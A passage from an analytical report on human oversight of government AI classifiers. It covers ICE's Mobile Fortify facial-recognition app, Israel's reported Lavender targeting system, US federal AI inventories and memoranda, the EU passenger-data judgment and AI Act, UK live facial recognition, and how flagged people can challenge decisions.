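Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that ICE treats a match in the app as "definitive". He added that an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identified someone as a foreigner. The encyclopedia entry *Mobile Fortify* quotes his statement, and 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* also reports that ICE told lawmakers a match should be trusted over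 a birth certificate. EPIC (2025) and 24 other organisations wrote in a letter to DHS that agents "apparently" had discretion to ignore such evidence, citing another 404 Media article.

These accounts may all go back to what officials told a few members of Congress, so they shouldn't count as three independent sources. They are good evidence that officials described the policy this way. A written instruction to officers would be stronger evidence, but EPIC's letter doesn't cite one, and even that wouldn't show how officers behave.

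ICE arrested a woman known as M-J-M-A- in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the judge's account of the arrest. An officer photographed her and the app returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". The app returned a different person for a second photograph, so at least one of the results was wrong. 404 Media, drawing on a CBP official's testimony, reports that both names were incorrect, and the woman's lawyers say the same.

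This officer evidently didn't regard the match as definitive, but the woman was detained anyway. ICE moved her the same day to a facility in Tacoma, in the neighbouring state of Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. ICE released her after her lawyers asked the court to intervene. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which would give officers a reason to go ahead with an arrest despite doubts.

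We can infer almost nothing about the app's error rate from one woman's case. ICE had used the app about 100,000 times by February 2026, according to WIRED reporting summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. But the size of the search is a reason to expect mistakes. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes a related app, believed to be Mobile Fortify itself, that searches more than 250 million records. By the earlier formula, keeping false matches to 0.3% of searches would require a false match rate of about one in 83 billion per comparison. Officers also take the photographs on the street, where they can't control the light or the angle.

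The order of the checks makes the problem worse. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's description of DHS's privacy analysis, officers search by face first and can scan fingerprints if the face search finds no match. An officer who gets a wrong match may therefore never run the more reliable fingerprint check. The Oregon judge noted that nothing short of fingerprinting would have established the woman's identity with certainty. Requiring a fingerprint scan before any arrest based on a face match would be an easy improvement, although it would help only with people whose prints were already on file.

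ICE began using Mobile Fortify without a privacy impact assessment specific to the app or an assessment of the AI's impact. EPIC reports that officials acknowledged that the app required a privacy impact assessment but decided that existing documents covered it. One of those documents concerns people under investigation or subject to removal, but officers can scan anyone they meet, including citizens, and DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years. In its 2025 inventory, DHS listed the AI impact assessment, testing and independent review as "in progress", although the app had been operational since 20 May 2025.

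CBP, which developed the app, describes a different practice at the border. According to EPIC, it does not treat a face match there as definitive and checks federally issued identity documents when there is a problem. The comparison isn't entirely fair to ICE, because travellers at an airport normally carry passports and many people on the street carry no papers. CBP's own agents also use the app away from the border. 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street* describes a video, apparently from Chicago, in which a Border Patrol agent has a colleague scan a boy without identification. The colleague looks at his phone and then asks the boy for his name. Asking for a name is a weak check if the match is wrong and the boy has no way to prove it.

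A 2023 DHS directive forbade staff to take enforcement action based solely on a face match. In November 2025, EPIC asked DHS whether that directive was still in force. WIRED later reported that DHS had approved the app after removing department-wide limits on facial recognition.

The app spread during 2026. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) write in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that agents used it throughout a large operation in Minnesota. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that by June some local police had access to an ICE face-recognition app and DHS planned to offer one to more than 1,000 local agencies. In October, Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* that ICE had deployed 12 AI applications and was linking its data systems.

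The local version may leave even less room for review. According to the privacy document that Biometric Update describes, the app would send the officer a text message with an instruction either not to detain the person or to contact ICE with a reference code. A deputy who sees only this message can't compare two faces. DHS had filled in most of its missing safeguard entries by July, but a completed entry doesn't show how often officers reject wrong matches.

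### Lavender

The dispute over Lavender, the system that Israel reportedly used to select targets in Gaza, also began with how long reviewers spent on each case. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers also said the military knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

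The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. That rule could have existed even if the officers' accounts are accurate, because staff under pressure don't always follow rules. Reviewing all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly flagged would take about 206 hours at twenty seconds each and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each.

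A later account gives more weight to the confidence levels that commanders chose than to hurried operators. This is plausible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a strict threshold produces 1,000 names, of which 100 are wrong, and a looser one produces 2,000, of which 500 are wrong. Hurried operators who catch 5% of mistakes would approve 95 wrong names at the strict threshold and 475 at the looser one. Careful operators who catch half would still approve 250 at the looser threshold, more than the hurried ones would approve at the strict one.

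But if careful operators could catch 90% of mistakes, only 50 wrong names would remain even at the looser threshold, and haste would matter more. The answer therefore depends partly on what evidence the operators had. If a file was full of links to suspected militants, they would have little chance of catching a mistake, whether they took 20 seconds or ten minutes. An auditor would need to know how long operators took, who set the threshold, when it changed and how many names each change added.

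The public evidence does not fully support either side's account. Several officers described superficial approval in detail, and the military acknowledges having a database that helps analysts identify targets. But the officers were anonymous, and the military has not published logs that would show the typical review time, the threshold on a given date or how many approved targets were wrong. The 20-second figure is best understood as one officer's description of his own work, and his colleagues may or may not have worked the same way.

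### What the US inventories show about oversight

DHS's entry for Mobile Fortify is one of thousands in the inventories that US federal agencies have published of their AI uses. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, November 2026) compares three years of these inventories, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. It also traces 1,332 uses from the 2024 inventory to the 2025 one, mostly by matching titles and descriptions, because the entries have no permanent identifiers.

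Agencies reported established training for operators in only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025, or about 41 of 227, judging by the study's other figures. Operators in the remaining uses may also have had training, since the Department of Justice described all of its training as in progress and the Department of Veterans Affairs left the question blank every time. Even where agencies reported established training, their entries didn't describe what operators had learned about interpreting or overriding an output.

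Of the traced uses, agencies classed 272 as affecting people's rights or safety in 2024. By 2025, they no longer classed 44 of these, about one in six, as high-impact, so they no longer had to answer questions about testing, training, monitoring and appeals for those uses. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 straight to "not high-impact", which required no justification, and gave none for 18 of them.

This may have innocent explanations too. New policy memoranda had changed the categories, and some agencies may have narrowed what a system did. But the Department of Justice described the outputs of LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records-search service, identically in both years while moving it out of the sensitive category. It used the same sentence to justify all 32 of its entries of this kind. That repetition is a reason to check several of the department's classifications, just as an auditor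 would want to open several files after finding that a reviewer had pasted the same reason into 32 of them.

The inventories contain little information about review. In 2024 agencies had to state whether a system could act without direct human involvement, and they answered no for more than 60% of entries. The 2025 form no longer included the question. In the entry for one passenger-screening model, DHS acknowledged possible false positives and bias against certain kinds of traveller, but did not say who reviews a flagged traveller or how anyone would notice a missed threat.

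DHS also changed its answers without explanation. In 2024 it described an established way to contest the Hurricane Score, ICE's rating of the risk that someone would abscond. In 2025 it wrote that the law ruled out an appeal. It also removed country of origin from the list of demographic features and no longer mentioned bias as a source of uncertainty. Someone who read only the later entry would have no reason to ask about these changes.

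Das and colleagues recommend that agencies keep old versions, explain every reclassification and describe oversight as a set of conditions. These would include when the review takes place, what evidence reviewers receive, how much time and training they have, and whether they can reject an output. An auditor would then have specific claims to test, but the description would still be the agency's own account, so someone would have to check it against other records.

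### Logs, leaks, testimony and inventories

| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | How long each decision took, the score and threshold, and every override | Whether the reviewer examined the evidence, and who was right |
| Leaks | Internal manuals, instructions and designs that the agency hasn't published | Whether staff follow them, and what the leaker left out |
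| Testimony | What an officer saw, believed and did in one case | How common the case is |
| Inventories | Which systems an agency admits to using and which safeguards it claims | What happened to anyone who was flagged |

Mobile Fortify first became public through leaks, including an email that told officers to use it on people whose identity they didn't know. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* then drew on user manuals to describe which government databases the app searches and what it can return. The DHS inventory later gave the first official confirmation that the Japanese company NEC supplied the technology, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. But the inventory listed connected systems in separate entries, so readers had to work out for themselves how a scan on the street might affect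 later decisions.

An officer in Woodburn looked at a match and wasn't sure, which came out because a judge ordered the agents involved in the arrest to appear and answer questions. None of these documents could have shown it. But testimony is biased toward failures, since people sue over arrests that went wrong and a correct match seldom leads to a hearing. It is therefore good evidence that a safeguard can fail, but not of how often that happens.

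A court can also order an agency to keep records it didn't keep before. The Oregon judge ordered the government to report every 30 days on warrantless immigration arrests in the state and to document the circumstances of each. The government has appealed the injunction. If the reports continue, they could show whether officers assess each person before an arrest, but they wouldn't cover scans that didn't lead to an arrest.

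Written policies are weaker evidence of practice than any of these sources. Stanley, an analyst at the ACLU, notes that police departments are careful to say they use face recognition only for leads and verify identity by other means. The police in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy, according to a lawsuit by a man they arrested for cheque fraud after a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a detective allegedly relied on the match alone. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The man had shown that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque, and a detective could have checked this before the arrest.

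The best available test of Mobile Fortify would combine records that DHS should already have. The department keeps every photograph taken with the app, and officers often fingerprint people after an arrest. An independent inspector could randomly sample 500 arrests that followed a face match and compare the name the app returned with the identity established by fingerprints. If the two differed in 25 cases, the estimated error rate for such arrests would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 7%. The inspector could then read those 25 files to see whether the officer had expressed any doubt, what other evidence was available and how long the person was held.

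This sample would leave out wrong matches that officers noticed in time and people they released without taking fingerprints. It would measure the mistakes that got through the review, but not the share that officers caught. To estimate that share, ICE would also have to record every match an officer rejects, with the reason. Officers could enter the rejection and the reason on the phone in a few seconds.

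## Meeting legal duties and answering to people outside the agency

An agency can run every test and audit described so far voluntarily. Law matters most when an agency is unwilling, because it determines which safeguards are compulsory and who outside the agency may examine them. For example, an inspector can check Mobile Fortify's matches against fingerprints only if someone with legal authority grants access to the records.

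### The EU judgment on passenger data

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data. In 2019 Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the directive behind the law respected fundamental rights. In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly, holding that the powers it grants must go no further than is strictly necessary (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022).

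The legal scholars Thönnes and Vavoula explain on Verfassungsblog that the Court ruled out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. The Court's reason was that the directive calls the fixed patterns that Passenger Information Units use "pre-determined criteria", and criteria aren't pre-determined if a program can rewrite them.

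The Court also concluded that opaque technology may deprive people of their right to an effective remedy, which Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. If nobody can say why a program matched a passenger, the officer who reviews the match has little to check. The passenger can't tell whether the match came from a wrong record, a discriminatory criterion or a good reason, and so can't decide whether to sue or what to argue.

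This gives reasons a value that test results can't replace. An analyst judging a voice match mainly needs to know how often such matches are wrong, but an average error rate is not much help to a passenger in court, who has to show that one particular match was wrong.

The judgment requires staff to review every match individually and by non-automated means, and their conclusion takes precedence over the program's result. National law must give them clear and precise rules for this review, and they must document it. The criteria must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt, and each unit must revise them regularly to reduce false positives. The criteria also must not indirectly disadvantage a protected group, for example by using address as a proxy for ethnic origin.

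The judgment is strong on causal power, one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, because a reviewer's decision prevails. It is weaker on the other three because it leaves the content of the review rules to each country and sets no minimum time per match. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that staff who face thousands of false matches can engage with them properly. They also warn of selective adherence, in which reviewers accept the matches that fit their own stereotypes and reject the others. An agency can test for this by giving reviewers files that differ only in the traveller's nationality.

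Campaigners wanted the Court to go further, and EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) calls the directive's survival regrettable. The Court's reliance on human review is reasonable only if someone measures whether the review works.

### Which machine learning the judgment bars

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the limit on self-learning systems applies. On a narrow reading, it covers only software that keeps changing its own criteria while in use, so developers could still train a neural network on past cases, have staff approve it and then freeze it.

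A broader reading relies on the Court's concern about opacity, which also applies to frozen networks because they are just as hard to understand as ones that are still learning. In *Court ruling on passenger data*, Patrick Breyer interprets the judgment as barring black-box machine-learning algorithms from assigning risk values to passengers. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria, which could affect tools that only suggest patterns to staff.

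| Design | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A network that adjusts its own weights every week | Barred | Barred |
| A neural network that staff approve and then freeze | Allowed | Barred |
| A frozen scorecard whose points staff can read | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A fixed rule that an analyst writes after software finds a pattern | Allowed | Doubtful unless the analyst can justify the rule independently |

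The narrow reading fits the wording of the ban better, but an agency using a frozen network must still comply with the rest of the judgment. Staff must be able to review each match against objective criteria, and passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work. An agency that can't say why its network matched someone will struggle to meet either requirement, so the readable scorecard is the safer purchase under both readings.

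Retraining raises a similar problem. If a manager approves each year's new version with one click, the human intervention is only nominal. In a real review, the manager would see which weights had changed, how error rates had shifted for each nationality, and which past passengers the new version would treat differently.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers many more systems. It classes many tools used by police and border authorities as high-risk, including lie detectors, assessments of the security risk a traveller poses, and remote biometric identification, which picks people out by comparing their faces with a database. It excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

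Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse an output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

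These duties resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, but Article 14 doesn't say how many wrong outputs an overseer has to catch. A developer could therefore meet much of the article without showing that overseers catch errors, so an agency that wants evidence of compliance should run seeded cases.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. Public authorities run watch-list searches mainly for these purposes, so the exception could remove the safeguard from most cases where a false match leads to an arrest.

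The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a contractor runs them. An intelligence service can therefore use a face matcher without meeting Article 14, while a police force using the same software has to comply. If the service lends its system to the police for an ordinary investigation, the exclusion no longer covers that use. Police and intelligence services both do counterterrorism work, which gives agencies a reason to describe a shared system as a national-security one. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies to the agencies, but it doesn't list design requirements as the Act does.

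Since February 2025, authorities have been banned from using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A model that scored travellers on age, nationality and spending habits would likely fall under the ban if officers relied on the score alone, but the developer could argue that having a human reviewer makes it lawful. That argument should depend on whether the reviewer has any objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime to assess.

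The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended several EU digital rules, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the security uses described here. Agencies have until then to prepare for Article 14. An agency that signs a five-year contract now should write the duties into it, because adding logs or an override function to a finished product may cost far more than building them in.

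### Travel authorisation and risk indicators

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will extend automated screening to people who don't need a visa. They will apply online before travelling, and software will compare each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. The EU has repeatedly postponed the system's launch.

The screening rules are an algorithm that compares an applicant with risk indicators. Each indicator combines facts such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, will set the indicators using evidence such as unusually high rates of overstaying. If an applicant matches one, staff in a national unit must assess the application individually and may not refuse it automatically because of the match.

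Suppose 1% of all applicants overstay, but 4% of young men from one city do. An indicator for that group flags people who are four times as likely to overstay as the average applicant, but 96% of them would have left on time. The national unit then needs evidence about the individual, and an application form contains little. The reviewer might ask for a return ticket or an employer's letter, which at least gives an honest applicant something to provide.

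In Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023), the legal scholar Evelien Brouwer points out that the rules for ETIAS and passenger data forbid criteria based on ethnicity or religion, but other data can reveal or correlate with both. City of residence and occupation are obvious candidates. An inspector could compare how often the indicators flag applicants from different regions, although data on ethnicity will usually be missing.

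ETIAS also shows how late the AI Act may reach some important systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave the EU's large migration and border databases until the end of 2030 to comply. The *Ligue des droits humains* judgment concerned a different law, but the fundamental rights it interprets also apply to ETIAS. Its requirements for review and remedies are therefore the better guide for ETIAS's first years of operation.

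### US national-security rules before and after June 2026

The United States has no general statute like the AI Act. Its rules on how intelligence agencies use AI come mainly from presidential memoranda, which a later president can replace.

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. The accompanying framework prohibited agencies from, among other things, letting AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status or circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. It treated other uses as high-impact, including classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist. For those uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, obtain an evaluation from someone outside the development team, train operators to recognise automation bias and keep human oversight. A senior official could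 waive these requirements.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and "associated guidance". On an ordinary reading, that guidance includes the 2024 framework. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers directives that individual agencies wrote to carry out NSM-25, such as ODNI's requirement to tell recipients when AI has produced the data they receive.

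NSPM-11 sets out four policies: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance policy requires agencies to test systems and ensure that they are reliable, robust and controllable. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The accountability policy forbids using AI for censorship, for embedding ideological bias or for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. NSPM-11 also orders a training curriculum that covers the limitations of advanced AI.

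The text doesn't list high-impact uses, mention automation bias or require anyone to review an individual output before acting on it. It leaves those details to later documents. Officials had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a classified annex and a governance policy that should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". The policy could restore much of the 2024 framework or very little. The public can't compare the classified annex with what it replaced.

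NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of a system on which American personnel depend, or substantially modify it without the government's approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, predicts that the four policies will become contract requirements and notes that agencies are to end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with them. The government has good reason to limit suppliers' control, since a supplier could otherwise disable a system during a crisis. But the limits also prevent a supplier that discovers a serious fault from switching the classifier off, which makes the agency's own stopping rule more important.

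Supporters emphasise competition with other countries. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* treats frameworks like this one as a way for governments to speed up innovation and secure a technological advantage. The memorandum itself blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises the memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

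EPIC's criticism fairly describes the published text, which sets obligations without saying how anyone will check them. The supporters are right that delay can also do harm, because analysts may keep using a worse tool while a better one waits for approval. But the memorandum gives no example of a harmful delay caused by the 2024 framework, and agencies can approve a tool quickly while still reviewing individual flags and testing the reviewers every month.

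A flagged person cannot enforce either memorandum in court, because NSPM-11 and NSM-25 both include a standard clause saying that they create no enforceable rights. The change from NSM-25 to NSPM-11 therefore mainly affects what agencies must do internally.

### The separate rules for civilian uses

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025, covers classifiers outside national-security systems. It defines a use as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before such use, an agency must test the system and assess its impact. It must also train operators, monitor performance, provide human oversight with a fail-safe, and offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

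| | 2024 national-security framework | NSPM-11 | Civilian rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Rescinded in June 2026 | In force | In force |
| Testing | Realistic tests and independent evaluation | Required, with methods left to later documents | Required before high-impact use |
| Human review | Required for high-impact uses | No review of individual outputs specified | Required for high-impact uses |
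| Appeal | Mainly for the government's own staff | None mentioned | Required where appropriate |

The rules that apply to a classifier can depend more on the computer system it runs on than on the harm it could do. A border agency that scores a traveller on an ordinary government network has to follow the civilian rules, while an intelligence agency that scores the same traveller on a classified network follows NSPM-11. The traveller is unlikely to learn which agency flagged them.

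The civilian rules are much more specific, but agencies largely oversee their own compliance. Each agency decides whether a use is high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive requirements. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the safeguards to high-impact systems or stop using those systems. ICE began using Mobile Fortify long before its safeguards were complete. The duty to offer appeals "where appropriate" has little force if the agency alone decides what is appropriate, and DHS recorded an appeal process as "not applicable" for one passenger-screening tool.

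### Live facial recognition in UK immigration enforcement

The UK has instead published detailed policies for a single technology, live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist and alerts staff to possible matches. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports* (2025) reports that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, planned a time-limited trial to find people returning in breach of a deportation order. The first rules called for fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces.

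The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force* gives results from Holyhead, a Welsh ferry port. The first three-day trial scanned 2,038 faces and found no matches. The second scanned 5,474 and produced two alerts, one of which led to an arrest. Even if the other alert was wrong, the false alert rate was one in about 7,500 faces. A system with a rate of one in 1,000 would be expected to produce seven or eight false alerts, and the chance of it producing one or none is less than 1%. So the trials are fairly good evidence that the system met its limit at that port, but they don't show how many people on the watchlist it missed.

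The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, the February 2026 version of the rules, described deployments for law-enforcement purposes at specified ports. According to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), the version of 8 October 2026 covers administrative immigration functions as well as criminal ones. It requires restricted watchlists and a specific justification for each use, and forbids enforcement action based solely on an automated alert. An impact assessment published two weeks later explains that administrative and criminal uses fall under different parts of data-protection law.

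Facial recognition may soon be used more widely. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the Home Office is considering it for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, a false alert rate of one in 1,000 would mean up to 100 wrong alerts daily. At the rate measured at Holyhead, there would be about 13 a day.

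An officer can catch many of these by comparing the traveller with the watchlist photograph, but that comparison can't reveal a mistake in the watchlist. If a database wrongly records that a woman's permission to stay has expired, the camera can identify her correctly and the officer can confirm the match, but she still shouldn't be stopped. The3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, cites earlier errors in digital visa records and wants the Home Office to explain how it finds and corrects them before it uses the data to target people. The Dispute Index adds that the trade publication Computer Weekly asked the Home Office about this and got no response. A useful review rule would require officers to check the current immigration record and any pending appeal before they detain someone.

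New controls on police use may not close this gap. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a legal code of practice, independent testing for bias, and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force. The announcement doesn't mention immigration enforcement, so an immigration officer and a police officer working beside the same camera could be under different supervision.

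### Secrecy and the double black box

None of these rules settles how much a flagged person may learn. Agencies have serious reasons to keep criteria secret. Disclosure helps smugglers evade detection and can expose an informant, a foreign partner or an ongoing investigation.

Even confirming whether someone has been flagged can help an adversary. If each of a terrorist group's ten members can ask whether he is on a watchlist, the group will send the ones who aren't. This is the best argument for refusing to confirm or deny individual cases. It weakens once an agency has acted openly, because a traveller who is searched on every trip or turned away at the gate already knows that something is wrong. Refusing to confirm the flag then hides little from a guilty traveller, and it leaves an innocent one with no way to correct the record.

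In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national-security lawyer, examines how AI can make national-security decisions harder to oversee. The outer box is secrecy, which already makes it hard for Congress, courts and the public to judge whether these decisions are lawful and sensible. Democracies partly compensate by relying on insiders, such as agency lawyers and inspectors general, who can read the secret file and question the officials. AI adds an inner box. If the officials themselves can't explain why a system selected someone, the file may not contain a reason for the insiders to assess.

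Deeks's argument explains why a security clearance isn't enough for oversight. An inspector who receives all the weights of a neural network may still understand very little about how it works. Cleared inspectors and courts can deal with secrecy, the outer box, while readable models, tests and records of outcomes deal with complexity, the inner one. A secret scorecard has only the outer box, so an inspector can examine it much as they would a secret written policy.

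Her proposals include a statute for high-risk national-security AI that draws on the US rules for covert action, under which the president approves an operation and Congress's intelligence committees learn of it. That model suits a few important decisions better than a classifier that flags thousands of travellers. Legislators couldn't approve each flag, but they could require an agency to report the system's purpose, threshold, tested error rates and any major change to them.

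### Contesting a flag without knowing the reason

A flagged person first has to learn that a flag exists. Thönnes and Vavoula think the *Ligue des droits humains* judgment implies a duty to notify passengers of verified matches, though neither the directive nor most national laws expressly require it. An agency can delay notice during an active investigation, but a fixed date for reconsidering the delay would stop it from becoming permanent by default.

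Under the judgment, authorities needn't reveal the criteria during the administrative stage, but they must let the person understand how the criteria and programs work. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and so must the person concerned unless state security prevents it. Brouwer asks how someone refused boarding can judge the chances of a discrimination claim without knowing the criteria. This is a weakness because many people will give up before they reach court, where they could see the evidence.

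Earlier cases help fill the gap. In *R.N.N.S.*, a country had refused a visa because another EU country objected, without telling the applicant why. The Court held that applicants must be able to learn the reasons for such a decision. In *ZZ*, the UK had excluded an EU citizen on security grounds. The Court required the state to prove that full disclosure would harm security, and required an independent court to check that claim. In any case, the person must learn the essence of the grounds.

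The "essence" is useful only if it contains enough detail for the person to respond to. An opaque model flagged the invented traveller because he paid cash for a one-way ticket. He can't respond to "security concerns", but if he is told that the problem was "the way you paid for your ticket", he can show that the airline's website rejected his card. A smuggler given the same explanation would learn that payment matters, which most smugglers would guess, but not the model's weights, its threshold or the importance of combining cash with a one-way ticket.

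In the United States, travellers who face repeated searches or delays can apply to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. The program can correct records and issue a number that the traveller enters with each booking, so that software can distinguish them from someone with a similar name. Its reply usually neither confirms nor denies that the person was on a watchlist. The number is a good remedy for mistaken identity, but it does much less for someone whom a model has rated as risky because of their own travel, since the system has identified the right person.

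Secrecy can hide a simple error, as it did in the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. Police detained her at San Francisco airport in 2005. She sued, and the government resisted disclosure for years. In 2014 a judge found that an FBI agent had mistakenly put her on the No Fly List by filling in a form the wrong way round. No machine learning was involved, and anyone who compared the form with its instructions could have found the error in minutes. It took a trial to uncover the error because nobody with a reason to check the form had been able to see it.

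An agency can also try to end a case by removing the person from the list. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that removal didn't end the case, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't relist the man for the same reasons. For a classifier, a lasting remedy would require the agency to correct the input, record the clearance in every connected system and check that the next version of the model doesn't flag the person again on the same facts.

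**Security-cleared advocates.** Since 1997, British courts and tribunals have used special advocates, independent lawyers cleared to read secret evidence, to argue for a person in closed hearings. After reading the evidence, the advocates generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission.

This restriction is especially damaging with classifiers. A special advocate could see that a cash payment caused the flag, but only the traveller knows that he paid cash because his card was rejected, and the advocate can't ask him. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reduced this problem for terrorism suspects under control orders, which severely restricted their lives. It ruled that they must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocate effectively. The advocate also needs a security-cleared expert and permission to rerun the model. With both,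 the advocate could show a judge that the same traveller would have passed if he had paid by card, or that the agency never tested the system on people like him.

Most flagged people will never apply for redress or go to court, so complaints are a poor measure of error. Inspectors can look for errors themselves by sampling flagged files. If a fault affects 1% of flags, a random sample of 300 files has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The *Ligue des droits humains* judgment supports such inspections by requiring that data protection officers and supervisory authorities have access to the flagging criteria. They also need the decision logs, because the criteria alone don't show whether staff reviewed the flags.

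If retention periods are too short, logs can be deleted before they are inspected. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Someone who learns of a flag eight months later may find that the score and the reviewer's entry have been deleted. An agency could keep the log of any flag that led to action until the deadline for a challenge has passed, while deleting data on people it never stopped.

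Inspectors can also act for individuals. Under EU police data-protection law, if the police refuse to show someone their own records, that person can ask the supervisory authority to check them. The authority may reply only that it has made the necessary checks. A Belgian man received this reply after the authorities refused him a security clearance for taking part in demonstrations. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that he must be able to challenge the supervisory authority's decision in court. This arrangement is useful for secret flags because the person can start the check without seeing the evidence, and a judge can examine whether the inspector checked properly.

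Inspectors also have to remain independent of the people they inspect, and a right of access to the logs is of little use when nobody can exercise it. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left the US watchdog without a quorum.

The table shows one workable way to divide access, assuming that a court can order more disclosure when a case requires it. This division goes beyond current law in several places, particularly on notice to the flagged person and published error rates.

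| Information | Flagged person | Cleared advocate | Reviewer | Inspector and court | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a flag occurred | Yes, after any justified delay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Totals only |
| Records about the person | Yes, except protected sources | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reason for the flag | Its essence, in enough detail to answer | In full | In full | In full | No |
| Score and threshold | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
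| Complete criteria or model | A general description | The parts that affect the case | A general description | Yes | A general description |
| Error rates | Overall | For similar cases | For similar flags | In full | Overall, with the number of test cases |
| Log of the human review | The outcome and how to appeal | For this case | For their own cases | For all cases | Yearly totals and results of seeded cases |
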